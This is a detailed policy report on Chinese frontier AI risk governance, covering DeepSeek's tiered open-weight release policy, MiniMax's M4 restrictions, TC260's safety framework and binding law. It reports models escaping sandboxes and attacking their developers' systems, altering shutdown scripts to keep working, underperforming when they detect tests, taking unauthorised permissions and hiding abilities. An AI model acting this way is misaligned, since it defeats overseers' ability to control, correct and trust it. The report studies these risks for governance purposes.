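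DeepSeek posted its 12-page document in the Transparency Center on its website. Its title calls it a summary, so a longer internal text may exist. According to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), the company calls the policy an internal framework for assessing and managing its models' risks. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's reason for the policy, which is that more and more research suggests frontier models may already have the potential to cause systemic harm.

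### The four risk areas

The policy covers what DeepSeek calls systemic risks, a term the European Commission (2025) also uses for the risks of the most advanced models. DeepSeek divides them into four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

DeepSeek's main concern about cyberattacks and biology is that AI lets people with little skill do what once took experts, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. Harmful manipulation means using persuasion or deception to change what large numbers of people believe or do. Loss of control includes a model copying or improving itself without human direction, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the most detailed English account of the policy. Liang had not mentioned this danger when he described self-improving AI to investors in May. The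 policy's four areas do not include the job losses that his colleague Chen Deli warned about in Wuzhen.

DeepSeek distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. A model that can deceive people but shows no inclination to is less dangerous than one that deceives them unprompted. The danger also depends on the resources a model can use and the setting in which it runs. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists three kinds of evaluation that follow from this: tests of capability, tests of propensity, and tests of whether the safeguards work. Someone who downloads a model with open weights can retrain it to behave differently, so for these models a good result on propensity is less reassuring and capability is the better guide to the danger.

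### Separate approval for downloads

People can use DeepSeek's models on the company's servers, through a website or an API (a connection for other software), or download the weights. Most of the weights are under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The policy requires separate approval for hosting a model and for releasing its weights.

DeepSeek's safety filters stay on its servers when it publishes a model's weights, so the company must first test the model in all four areas with the filters switched off. A week before the policy came out, Concordia AI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro had shown how much difference the filters can make.

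Testing a model with the filters switched off shows how it behaves when first downloaded, but not what a determined user could make it do after a month of retraining. In 2025, Z.ai reported tests of versions retrained for dangerous tasks, but reports on DeepSeek's policy mention no such tests.

### How the tiers work

For each risk area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest model whose weights anyone can already download, and with the leading model available only through a channel its developer controls, such as an API. The result puts the new model in one of three tiers.

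| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading controlled-access model | Analyse the model against red lines, reduce the risks, consider a phased release and obtain the ethics committee's approval |
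| L3 | At or above the leading controlled-access model | Show a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, record it internally in writing and obtain the committee's approval |

A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. 凤凰网 reports that if the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can postpone the release, choose a different version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

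The scores in the following example are invented, because DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no numerical limits. Suppose that in every area the strongest open-weight model scores 60 and the leading controlled-access model scores 80.

| Risk area | New model's score | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 55 | L1 |
| Cyberattacks | 70 | L2 |
| Harmful manipulation | 82 | L3 |
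| Loss of control | 58 | L1 |

Classifying the new model by its average of about 66 would put it well within L2 and hide its result for manipulation. DeepSeek therefore classifies each area separately, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also points out. But DeepSeek can only publish the weights as a whole, including both the model's knowledge of chemistry and its ability to persuade people, so a single L3 result is enough to trigger the strictest conditions.

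Suppose the experts set the red line for manipulation at 95. They must then decide whether a margin of 13 points is enough. If they decide it is not, DeepSeek could retrain the model until its manipulation score falls to 75, which would move it to L2. It could also withhold the weights and offer the model on its website behind filters, provided the model passes the separate approval for that channel.

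The experts would have no single score to rely on. A model might be excellent at planning a propaganda campaign but poor at persuading one sceptical person, so two careful specialists could put it in different tiers and also disagree about the red line.

When DeepSeek compares its model with an American company's, it can turn off its own filters but not the other company's. If it tests the American model through an API that refuses many dangerous requests, that model will look weaker than it is and DeepSeek's own model will reach L3 sooner, which makes the policy stricter. The policy becomes looser if DeepSeek's testers fail to bring out everything their own model can do.

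### When a rival releases a stronger model

A model's tier can change even if the model stays the same, because the tiers depend on other companies' models. In the example, DeepSeek's new model scores 82 for manipulation, which puts it in L3. If an American company then offers a model through its API that scores 90, DeepSeek's model drops to L2. If another developer later publishes the weights of a model that scores 85, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 for manipulation, and its release needs the committee's approval only because of its L2 result for cyberattacks.

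This design is based on marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what already exists. Someone who wants to spread propaganda and can already download a model that scores 85 gains little from one that scores 82. Withholding DeepSeek's model would barely hinder that person, but it would deprive researchers and small companies of a useful tool. A fixed limit would also restrain only the companies that adopt it. Google DeepMind has revised its own policy along similar lines, so the idea isn't unique to China.

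The main objection is that the model used for comparison may be too dangerous. Suppose the red line for cyberattacks is 75, and another developer with no risk policy publishes a model that scores 78. If DeepSeek's next model scored 77, it would be past the red line but still fall into L1, where the reported rules do not call for a red-line analysis. The ordinary safety assessment might still stop it.

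The comparison is with the strongest open-weight model, which can only get stronger because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. Each developer could truthfully say that its release added little danger while the total danger kept growing. A company whose model falls in L3 also has a reason to wait, since a competitor's release may move the model to a lower tier. If open-weight models remain about half a year behind closed ones, as British government testers estimate for hacking, L3 may often delay a release for some months rather than prevent it.

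A release with a lower score can also add risk. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, and few people own machines that can run it. Many more attackers could run a much smaller model with a slightly lower score, but that model would still count as L1.

Defenders of the design can point out that if every developer followed DeepSeek's rules, no model could become the strongest open-weight one without a red-line analysis. But Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, before DeepSeek had announced its tiers. If that model is the strongest open-weight one at hacking, DeepSeek can publish any model weaker at hacking as L1, regardless of what safety work Moonshot did. DeepSeek could close much of this gap by requiring a red-line analysis in every tier once the open-weight model used for comparison comes near a red line.

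### Where the red lines come from

The red lines are the part of the policy that should not depend on rivals. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek refers to the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published jointly, for the categories of these red lines. In the framework's first version, from July 2025, yellow lines were early warnings and red lines marked risks that a developer should not accept. A model that had crossed neither was suitable for routine release. If a model had crossed a yellow line, it needed stronger safeguards and controlled access. If it had crossed a red line, its developer had to suspend development or release.

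DeepSeek's three tiers and these three zones measure different things. A model can reach L3 in biology and still be far below the red line if even the best models in the world are poor at making biological weapons. A model in L1 may also have crossed a red line if a very dangerous model is already available for download.

Referring to the framework's categories also does not commit DeepSeek to the framework's thresholds. The company might use the same list of unacceptable outcomes but decide for itself how close a model has come to them. This matters for L3, which depends entirely on how close a model is to those outcomes.

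It is still better for outsiders to draw up the categories than for a company to invent its own. Concordia and the laboratory work on dangers that no single developer stands to gain from defining narrowly. Their independence is limited, since DeepSeek has been a paying client of Concordia. The framework has no legal force, and neither organisation can punish a developer for ignoring it.

### The case for open weights

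DeepSeek has long presented openness as part of its purpose. In an earlier guide to how its models work, it describes itself as a research team that explores AGI and keeps to an open-source approach. In the new policy, DeepSeek repeats the commitment and argues that open weights help academic research and economic innovation and let outsiders examine how a model behaves. It says they also strengthen defence, because a hospital or bank can run a model on its own machines to look for weaknesses, and independent programmers can build safety tools around it.

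The argument about defence is stronger than it may look, because a security team may be unwilling to send details of its own weaknesses to a foreign company's server, and with a downloaded model it does not have to. The team can also keep using the model if the developer raises its prices or a government cuts off access. But attackers get the same privacy. DeepSeek can notice a customer preparing an attack on its own servers and close the account, but it cannot do this with a downloaded copy.

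Releasing a model's weights does make it more transparent, because outside researchers can test it as often as they like without the developer's permission. However, the weights alone do not reveal what data the model was trained on. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese open-weight models, notes that few developers share their training data and code. It describes openness as a range, from models that nobody outside the company can use to ones that anyone can download under various licences.

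Under DeepSeek's policy, weak models remain freely available, stronger ones may be released in stages, and the most dangerous can be kept behind an API. According to Yicai Global, the aim is to preserve the value of open source while managing its risks. Liang had told investors that DeepSeek would probably release its strongest models openly, but their open release is now conditional. ChinaTechNews notes that users abroad might have access to DeepSeek's best models only through its API and be able to run only older or less risky ones on their own machines.

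The policy may also serve a political purpose. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July 2026, as Chinese open-weight models approached the frontier, analysts warned that a change in regulation might be imminent. That month Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, which some observers took as a sign that the question was settled. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees, because Xi also called for greater awareness of risk and for AI that is secure and controllable. He thinks the government insists on both open source and security and has not yet decided how to balance them. A developer that can show officials its own limits on dangerous releases gives them less reason to impose a general ban, though it is unknown whether DeepSeek had this in mind.

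### Who approves, who checks and who can change the rules

DeepSeek has set up an AI science and technology ethics committee to supervise the policy. Chinese law already requires some companies to have this kind of committee. DeepSeek's has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts when necessary. Most members work for the company whose release they are judging, and some may have spent months preparing it. However, insiders understand the model best, and a committee that includes security and legal staff is harder to rush than a single executive. A few permanent seats for outsiders would make it more independent.

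The committee's approval is compulsory only in L2 and L3, so whoever assigns the tier decides whether the model needs that approval. DeepSeek has tried to protect this step by separating the teams that evaluate models from those that manage releases, as ChinaTechNews reports. The separation is useful if evaluators can deliver bad news without damaging their careers, but outsiders cannot tell whether that is the case.

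No account of the policy mentions a compulsory outside check. DeepSeek hired Concordia for outside testing, but it could stop such testing without breaking the reported rules. IT之家 quotes DeepSeek's hope that the framework can evolve, which is sensible for a fast-changing technology. But no account names a person or body outside the company that must agree to changes, so DeepSeek can presumably also weaken the framework alone.

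The policy is strongest on publication. DeepSeek has promised that the model card for each future release, a document describing the model, will include the risks it assessed and its reasons for releasing the model. Anyone can check whether a card includes this. The company has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for its most capable models, so readers may learn that DeepSeek found the margin sufficient but not how large it was.

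Outsiders can check part of the rest once the weights are public, because a testing institute can then compare the model with its rivals. If it matched the leading controlled-access model at hacking and DeepSeek had treated it as L1, DeepSeek would struggle to explain the contradiction. Few closed models can be tested this thoroughly. However, the check comes after the release, when DeepSeek can no longer withdraw the model.

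The policy itself sets no legal penalty for a breach. 刘 doubts that AI companies will keep their own promises when safety conflicts with business. DeepSeek's business interests could favor either releasing or withholding a model. Open release has brought the company goodwill and attention, which gives it a reason to put a model in too low a tier. But a company that withholds a model's weights is the only one that can sell access to it, which gives it a reason to overstate the danger of its most profitable model. Without the analysis of the safety margin, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company is withholding a model for safety or for profit.

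### MiniMax and the M4 model

MiniMax had stronger evidence of danger. In its launch post, the company places M4 at the frontier of Chinese and open-source models for most tasks it observed. It also admits that M4 is well behind the best foreign models, according to Antipov (2026), in *Китайская MiniMax создала настолько опасный ИИ, что он атаковал собственных разработчиков*.

During training and testing, M4 found serious and previously unknown flaws in widely used software, broke some published encryption schemes, and proved able to escape its sandbox and attack MiniMax's own systems. Ma reports that the company strengthened its defences as a result. He describes a demonstrated ability, and it is unclear whether the testers had asked the model to attack, but Antipov's headline about the model attacking its own developers suggests a rebellion. DeepSeek's distinction between capability and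 propensity matters here because a model that breaks into its maker's systems unasked is much closer to a loss of control than a powerful tool that does so on instruction.

The encryption findings also need careful interpretation, because algorithms submitted to NIST, the American standards agency, are not necessarily adopted. AIAIAI.FYI's *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026) cites MiniMax's head of AI safety, who said that an M4 model had broken several such submissions. CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) links such results to a separate internal model, MIM, and explains that the broken schemes were competition entries and research designs, rather than the standards that protect most bank payments and messages. MiniMax has published the attack code, so cryptographers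 can examine the results without access to the model.

MiniMax withholds MIM from the public, though qualified researchers can ask for access. The public can use a version of M4 with weaker cyber abilities, while a version with the stronger abilities will go only to approved security researchers. Ma says these will be research institutions inside China. A security team in Brazil or Germany that maintains the same open-source software will presumably have to rely on flaws that others report.

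爱范儿's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026) reported on launch day that MiniMax planned to release M4's weights within weeks. TrustList's *MiniMax M4* (2026) adds that the release depends on safety evaluations by MiniMax and by third parties. The requirement for outside evaluation goes further than DeepSeek's policy reportedly does. MiniMax has not said publicly what result would stop the release.

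The hardest question is whether the weakened abilities will stay weak. If MiniMax only put a filter in front of the hosted model, the limit won't apply to downloaded weights. If it changed the model itself, the downloaded weights will include the limit, but skilled users may be able to train the abilities back in. The evaluations will be much more informative if outside testers get the exact weights MiniMax intends to publish and are allowed to retrain them.

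MiniMax made all these decisions without a published risk policy to judge them by. It had promised one when it joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025, but missed the deadline a few days later. The restrictions on M4 therefore show that the company was willing to limit a product it had already built, which is a greater sacrifice than signing a pledge, but they don't show what it will do with its next model. The delay also benefits MiniMax commercially, since it is meanwhile the only company that can sell access to M4.

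MiniMax seems to have been less worried about self-improvement. Antipov reports that early versions of M4 helped to improve the model and prepare its training data, and the launch post lists "RSI" (recursive self-improvement) among the model's strengths. DeepSeek's policy treats autonomous self-improvement as a form of loss of control. A model that speeds up its developers' work is different from one that improves itself without them, but the two companies' documents, published on the same day, discuss the subject in very different tones.

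### Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot

Much less is known about the other large developers. Ma writes that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have "reportedly" announced new restrictions to curb misuse of their models, but does not describe the restrictions or name any document. They could range from stricter terms of use to keeping weights private. Customer checks and filters on a hosted service would reduce misuse there but would not affect downloaded copies. Without more detail, the reported restrictions are weak evidence that the three companies have followed DeepSeek or MiniMax.

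Their release habits are easier to observe but do not show whether they withhold models for safety reasons. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about a month after launching the model, which might have given it time for safety tests or simply a month of exclusive sales. Alibaba kept some of its largest models closed well before the new restrictions and still publishes smaller ones. TechNode lists a new open model from Alibaba, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December, the day after DeepSeek announced its policy. A closed model is evidence of a safety measure only if its developer names the danger and says what would allow it to publish the weights.

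## Official guidance on frontier risk that carries no penalty

DeepSeek and MiniMax each decided for themselves when a model was too dangerous to publish. Chinese officials describe many of the same dangers in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which addresses the whole industry, not just the 20 or so companies that signed the domestic pledge. Thorbecke cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China.

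The standards committee TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September, under the CAC's guidance. The document is about 130 pages long, in Chinese and English. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, told state television that the framework is "not mandatory" but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the yearly updates help the CAC keep its influence over AI policy.

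The release came two days after Amodei's call for a slowdown but was not a reply to it. TC260 had published the two earlier versions at the same annual cybersecurity event, in September 2024 and September 2025. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the risks Anthropic described.

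### Three classes of risk

| Class | Where the danger comes from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment | Invented facts, poisoned training data, models that deceive their testers |
| Application | Mistaken, excessive or malicious use | Hijacked agents, robots that injure people, automated cyberattacks |
| Secondary | Effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics | AI that escapes human control |

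Xi Jinping and the foreign ministry used the same two words, "inherent" and "secondary", when they spoke about AI risks in 2026. TC260's list of "inherent" risks includes models that break rules to finish a task, take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, hide their abilities or refuse users' instructions. This makes it more likely that Xi meant misbehaving models as well as ordinary defects, though TC260 published its list two months after his speech.

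TC260 supports the list with cases reported in the industry. Some models changed or disabled a shutdown script to keep working. Others detected that they were in a test and deliberately did worse. Another exploited weaknesses in its test environment to break out and enter real systems. TC260 names no company, but the last case closely resembles the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

The same class also includes foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips and software. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so it covers export controls as well as deceptive models, though few American safety specialists would group the two together.

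TC260 criticises open-weight models for their familiar weaknesses, but it also objects that the developer of a closed model sets the rules alone and that outsiders struggle to audit them. Tang Jie of Z.ai could cite only the criticism of closed models in support of his memo.

### Loss of control and self-improvement

One of the framework's five principles is trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. Under it, TC260 calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. It singles out uncontrolled behavior by AI agents as a prominent risk.

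In the preface, TC260 goes further and writes that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It says that whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed people's ability to predict and control it "needs attention and vigilance" (需要予以关注和警惕). This is striking from an official committee because it treats self-improvement as already under way. But TC260 does not ask any developer in this passage to slow down, report its progress or stop. Four days later, CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) described a report by researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies on how AI could come to refine its own capabilities.

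These concerns grew over three versions. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) mentioned that AI might one day seize control from people, but only as one of several ethical risks. Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024) listed the framework's principles, which covered prudence, quick responses to risk and international cooperation. Version 2.0 made preventing loss of control a principle in its own right. In a commentary on the CAC's website, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change a "major leap", according to China Daily (2025). Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, also saw growing concern about the abuse of open-source models. Version 3.0 added separate categories for agents and robots, because AI had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks.

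### Grading risks and managing agents

SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes that version 2.0 also introduced principles for grading risks, which are in Appendix 1 of version 3.0. TC260 grades a risk by the AI system's capability, the setting in which people use it and how widely they use it. The grade determines how strong the safeguards should be. The same model could therefore need light precautions in a homework app and much stricter ones in a hospital or a power station.

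TC260's method differs from DeepSeek's tiers, which compare a model's abilities with those of its rivals. It has the advantage that a competitor's release does not lower a model's grade. But it is harder to apply to open weights than to a hosted AI service, because a developer publishing a model does not yet know whether a school or a power station will download it, or how many people will use it. Of the three criteria, the developer can judge only capability with any confidence.

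Appendix 2 is a framework for managing the risks of agents and, at about nine pages in Chinese, the longest of the three appendices. The main text divides these risks into four groups:

- **Identity and permissions.** Someone steals an agent's credentials, or the agent has more access than its task requires.
- **Planning.** The agent misunderstands its instructions, or an attacker replaces its goal.
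- **Tools.** An attacker tampers with a program the agent uses or with the data it returns.
- **Memory.** The agent stores false or sensitive information and later acts on it or leaks it.

Most of these are familiar computer security problems, and DeepSeek's engineers already restrict their agents' permissions for similar reasons. TC260 also describes a danger closer to loss of control, in which an agent with a legitimate task attacks another system, without being told to, because that would help it finish the task.

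### What the text asks of developers

In Chinese laws, the usual word for a duty is *yingdang* (应当), often translated as "shall". The preface and principles of the framework use neither this word nor the stronger *bixu* (必须, "must"). TC260 prefers "encourage" (鼓励), "promote" (推动) and "strengthen" (加强). Its firmest verbs are "strictly hold" (严守), applied to the bottom line of safety, and "ensure" (确保), applied to human control.

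Many of these sentences also lack a subject, which Chinese grammar allows. TC260 calls for "promoting" systems of monitoring and early warning without naming the authority or company that should build them. The principles show what officials worry about without specifying exactly what a developer must do.

TC260 gives separate guidelines to the people who develop models, build applications, operate them and use them. The part for model developers takes up about two pages in Chinese. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report from a state broadcaster, says that under the framework companies "need to" (*yao*, 要) build safety requirements into every step from design and development to launch, operation and withdrawal. *Yao* can mean "should" or "must", and "should" is the safer translation here because the document carries no penalties.

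The list of inherent risks makes TC260's expectations at the research stage more concrete by naming problems a company can act on before it has a product to sell. TC260 says models can fail to absorb safety rules because they get too little alignment during training, and it criticises developers that keep no record of where their training data came from. It also warns that poorly checked synthetic data (AI-generated data) can make a model worse and amplify its biases.

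Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the framework, describes a system of checks that combines company self-assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. This system would meet one of the main tests of an enforceable commitment, but part of it does not exist yet. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said in the same report that China urgently needs regular professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails.

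### Development as the first priority

In a single sentence, TC260 gives development and safety equal weight, but calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and preventing risks the starting point and the goal. Officials can cite this sentence to support or oppose a new restriction.

TC260 wants regulators to be tolerant of new technology and to use regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision with some room for mistakes. It wants them to act promptly only against dangers to the public's rights and interests, national security or human survival. The principles include no licensing requirement for frontier models and no pause in training.

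Chinese companies have little reason to object to the framework. Eric Xu of Huawei asked for faster development balanced with risk management, and the framework accommodates both. Thorbecke mentions Xu's wish to speed up alongside the warning about self-acceleration. The two conflict if faster development brings that danger closer, but TC260 does not draw this conclusion.

The committee goes further than the company leaders in asking for work on common rules for catastrophic risks. Neither Liang Wenfeng nor Tang is known to have proposed any such rules. The committee and the company leaders could also disagree about open weights. In a longer version of Wen's interview, republished in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer says that version 3.0 sets red lines for downloading and using open-source models. Those limits apply to the people who use a model, so they would burden DeepSeek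 or Z.ai much less than a ban on publishing it.

### How companies help to write the guidance

TC260 says it drafted version 3.0 with specialist bodies, research institutes and companies. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names only the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's technical centre. For version 2.0, Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) mentions "leading enterprises". The framework ends with a page of acknowledgements, but a company's name on such a page does not show what the company proposed or whether the committee agreed.

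Companies have more influence over technical standards, which turn general aims into tests and procedures. They can join TC260's working groups and help draft the standards. Chinese national standards are either mandatory (numbered GB) or recommended (GB/T). Industry associations also issue group standards, which are voluntary. According to 央广网, Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance wants associations to bring AI users and security firms together to write group standards, some of which could later become industry or national standards.

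The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association's draft *Agent capability grading and evaluation method* (2026) is a group standard at an early stage. If Tang's route works, a text like this could eventually guide companies across the country. The ministries keep some control over the direction of AI standards, because MIIT, the CAC and other authorities wrote the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which governs how China develops them.

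Involving companies makes sense because they know how their models fail and which tests are practical, but they can also steer a standard towards what they already do or sell. In June 2026 Xinhuanet, the website of the state news agency, published a safety guide for AI assistants with the research institute CAICT and others. The guide stresses the need for an authoritative knowledge base, and Xinhuanet's announcement of the guide recommends Xinhua's own material as a source.

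Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a research centre under MIIT has also invited companies and experts to help build a benchmark, a standard set of tests, for generative AI. The centre published the call on 13 July, with applications due the next day. The benchmark will score models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Automated attacks and stress tests, with human oversight, will check for invented facts, data leaks and "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

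None of the six headings mentions cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, although value alignment could include some tests for loss of control. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. TC260's 2024 security requirements for generative AI services also list 31 risks in five categories, which range from political content and discrimination to commercial violations and infringements of personal rights. If the ministry is using the same list, a good score will be evidence that a chatbot is unlikely to embarrass its developer or the government, but will provide little evidence about whether the model could help someone attack a power grid.

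### How guidance becomes binding

Guidance can become binding when a binding rule refers to it or to a standard based on it. AI labelling is the clearest example. In August 2023, TC260 published a voluntary practice guide on labelling AI-generated content. In March 2025, the authorities issued a mandatory national labelling standard, along with binding rules that require companies to comply with such standards. Both took effect that September.

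A regulator can also make a document hard to ignore by using it in a review. TC260's 2024 security requirements were formally a technical document, but in them TC260 told companies to test their services against the requirements and submit the results when filing a public chatbot with the CAC. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers had to be acceptable. TC260 also asked developers to watch for long-term dangers such as self-replication and help with biological weapons, but set no comparable pass mark for them. A recommended national standard on the same subject as the requirements took effect in November 2025.

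Government buyers could have a similar effect. The guide from Xinhuanet and CAICT grades AI assistants from L1, for basic compliance, to L5, for protection against sophisticated and persistent attackers. A higher level means better protection, whereas in DeepSeek's policy it means a more capable and potentially more dangerous model. An expert who worked on the guide said government bodies could use the levels to choose products, and a reviewer recommended them for market access and supervision. These are only proposals so far, but the guide would become compulsory for suppliers in practice if public tenders began to require a particular level.

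Courts could also use the framework to decide what a careful company would have done, although this is not yet an established practice. In an opinion in autumn 2026, the Supreme People's Court made liability for harm from generative AI software depend on whether the provider was at fault. According to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, the official commentary adds that greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers. If a Chinese developer's agent escaped from a test and damaged a hospital's records, the developer would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the escape, because TC260 described that danger in September 2026.

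## Binding Chinese law and how it is enforced

A Chinese developer cannot legally open a chatbot to the mainland public until the CAC has accepted its filing. Ignoring TC260's safety framework, by contrast, carries no fine. No single statute creates the filing duty, and the Supreme People's Court (2026) noted in its 7 September opinion on AI disputes that China still had no dedicated AI law. Developers must instead follow a series of rules that the CAC and the ministries issue themselves, along with general laws on cybersecurity, personal data and civil liability.

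| Stage | Main rules and when they took effect | Lead authority | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Trial measures on science ethics review (December 2023); AI ethics review rules (2026) | Ministry of Science and Technology; MIIT | Orders to correct or stop, repayment of public money, bans on publicly funded research |
| Before launch | Algorithm provisions (March 2022); deep synthesis provisions (January 2023); Interim Measures for generative AI (August 2023) | CAC | Warning, order to correct, suspension; up to 100,000 yuan under the algorithm provisions |
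| Content | Interim Measures; amended Cybersecurity Law (January 2026) | CAC | Up to 10 million yuan in the gravest cases, closure, loss of licence |
| Labelling | Labelling measures (September 2025) | CAC, with MIIT, the police and the broadcasting regulator | Those in other laws |
| Disclosure | Algorithm provisions; Interim Measures | CAC | As before launch |
| Complaints and incidents | Interim Measures; cybersecurity incident reporting measures (November 2025) | CAC and police | Those in the Cybersecurity Law and other laws |
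| AI companions | Rules on human-like interactive services (July 2026) | CAC | Orders to correct or suspend the service |

At the exchange rate of autumn 2026, 100,000 yuan is about $15,000 and 10 million yuan is about $1.5 million. The Personal Information Protection Law allows much larger fines for misusing personal data, up to 50 million yuan or 5% of a company's annual turnover.

### From the laboratory to the public

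Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a large model called Heron and wants to launch a chatbot with it. Its first duty under the 2023 trial measures applies before it has a product: it must set up an ethics committee if its AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas. The committee needs at least seven members, which probably explains the minimum size of DeepSeek's. For some projects, outside experts must then repeat the committee's review. These include algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger people's safety or health. Heron could well fall into the first group.

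In late 2023, *New report on the state of AI safety in China* described the review system as unfinished. Separate rules for AI ethics review followed in 2026, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Because this review applies before a model has any users, it would be a natural place to check whether Heron could help with hacking or biological weapons, but the AI categories on the 2023 list mention neither.

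The Interim Measures then require a security assessment and a filing for any generative service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers almost every public chatbot. The algorithm provisions had already created a filing system for recommendation software. The deep synthesis provisions extended it to AI-made or AI-altered text, images, sound and video, including deepfakes.

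The company tests Heron itself, normally against the requirements TC260 wrote in 2024. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and Heron must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. The company sends the results to the provincial internet office, along with its keyword lists and its instructions to the people who label training data. The provincial office examines the file and forwards it to the CAC in Beijing.

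A company cannot open a chatbot to the public until the authorities accept its filing, although the Chinese word for filing (*bei'an*, 备案) suggests that it only has to notify them. *AISN #15*, a July 2023 issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, reported that even Baidu was still waiting for approval of Ernie and that no large language model was publicly available in China. Baidu opened Ernie to the public on 31 August.

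Once Heron is online, the company is legally responsible for its output, much as a publisher is. The Interim Measures forbid content such as that which incites subversion, harms national unity, promotes terrorism or discriminates. If Heron produces illegal content, the company must stop and remove it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. The company must also get its training data from lawful sources. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research that found political requirements increasingly built into China's technical standards for generative AI, so a company may have to meet them as part of what looks like an engineering test.

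The amended Cybersecurity Law adds an article on AI. According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, the state will support research, data and computing power, improve ethics guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. These are government tasks, so they give Heron's developer no new duty. The higher fines elsewhere in the law affect the company more directly.

Under the 2025 measures, the company must also label Heron's output with a notice that people can see or hear, and put hidden data in each file to identify its origin. A user may ask for a copy without the visible notice, but the company must then keep a record for at least six months. Social media platforms must check for the hidden data and warn their users.

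The algorithm provisions require companies to tell users the basic principles, purpose and main workings of their algorithms. DeepSeek's guide to its models is one such disclosure, though it does not name the rule it answers. The guide says that DeepSeek filters hate speech, pornography and violence out of its training data, that a small part of the later training material may come from users, and that users can opt out. On misuse, it mentions privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination. It does not mention cyberattacks or loss of control, which DeepSeek's December 2026 policy covers. The Interim Measures let officials demand an explanation of a model's training data and algorithms, so they can learn more than the public.

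The company must also give the public a way to complain and deal with complaints promptly. Since November 2025, most network operators have had four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident to the provincial internet office, while operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour. A large leak of Heron's user data would count as a serious incident. If Heron deceived its testers or broke out of a sandbox without doing serious damage, the company would probably not have to report it. Gong Ke's call for compulsory reporting of AI accidents suggests that he sees the same gap.

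If the company gives Heron a personality and sells it as a friend, the companion rules apply too. They ban virtual partners for minors and require parental consent for children under 14. A University of Cologne article describes what appear to be the same rules. A provider must remind users after two hours of continuous use and must not prolong conversations to stop them leaving. It must also carry out a security assessment at launch, after major technical changes, and when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The user thresholds are precise and easy to check, but they measure a service's popularity rather than the capability of the model behind it.

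### Three cases at the edge of the law

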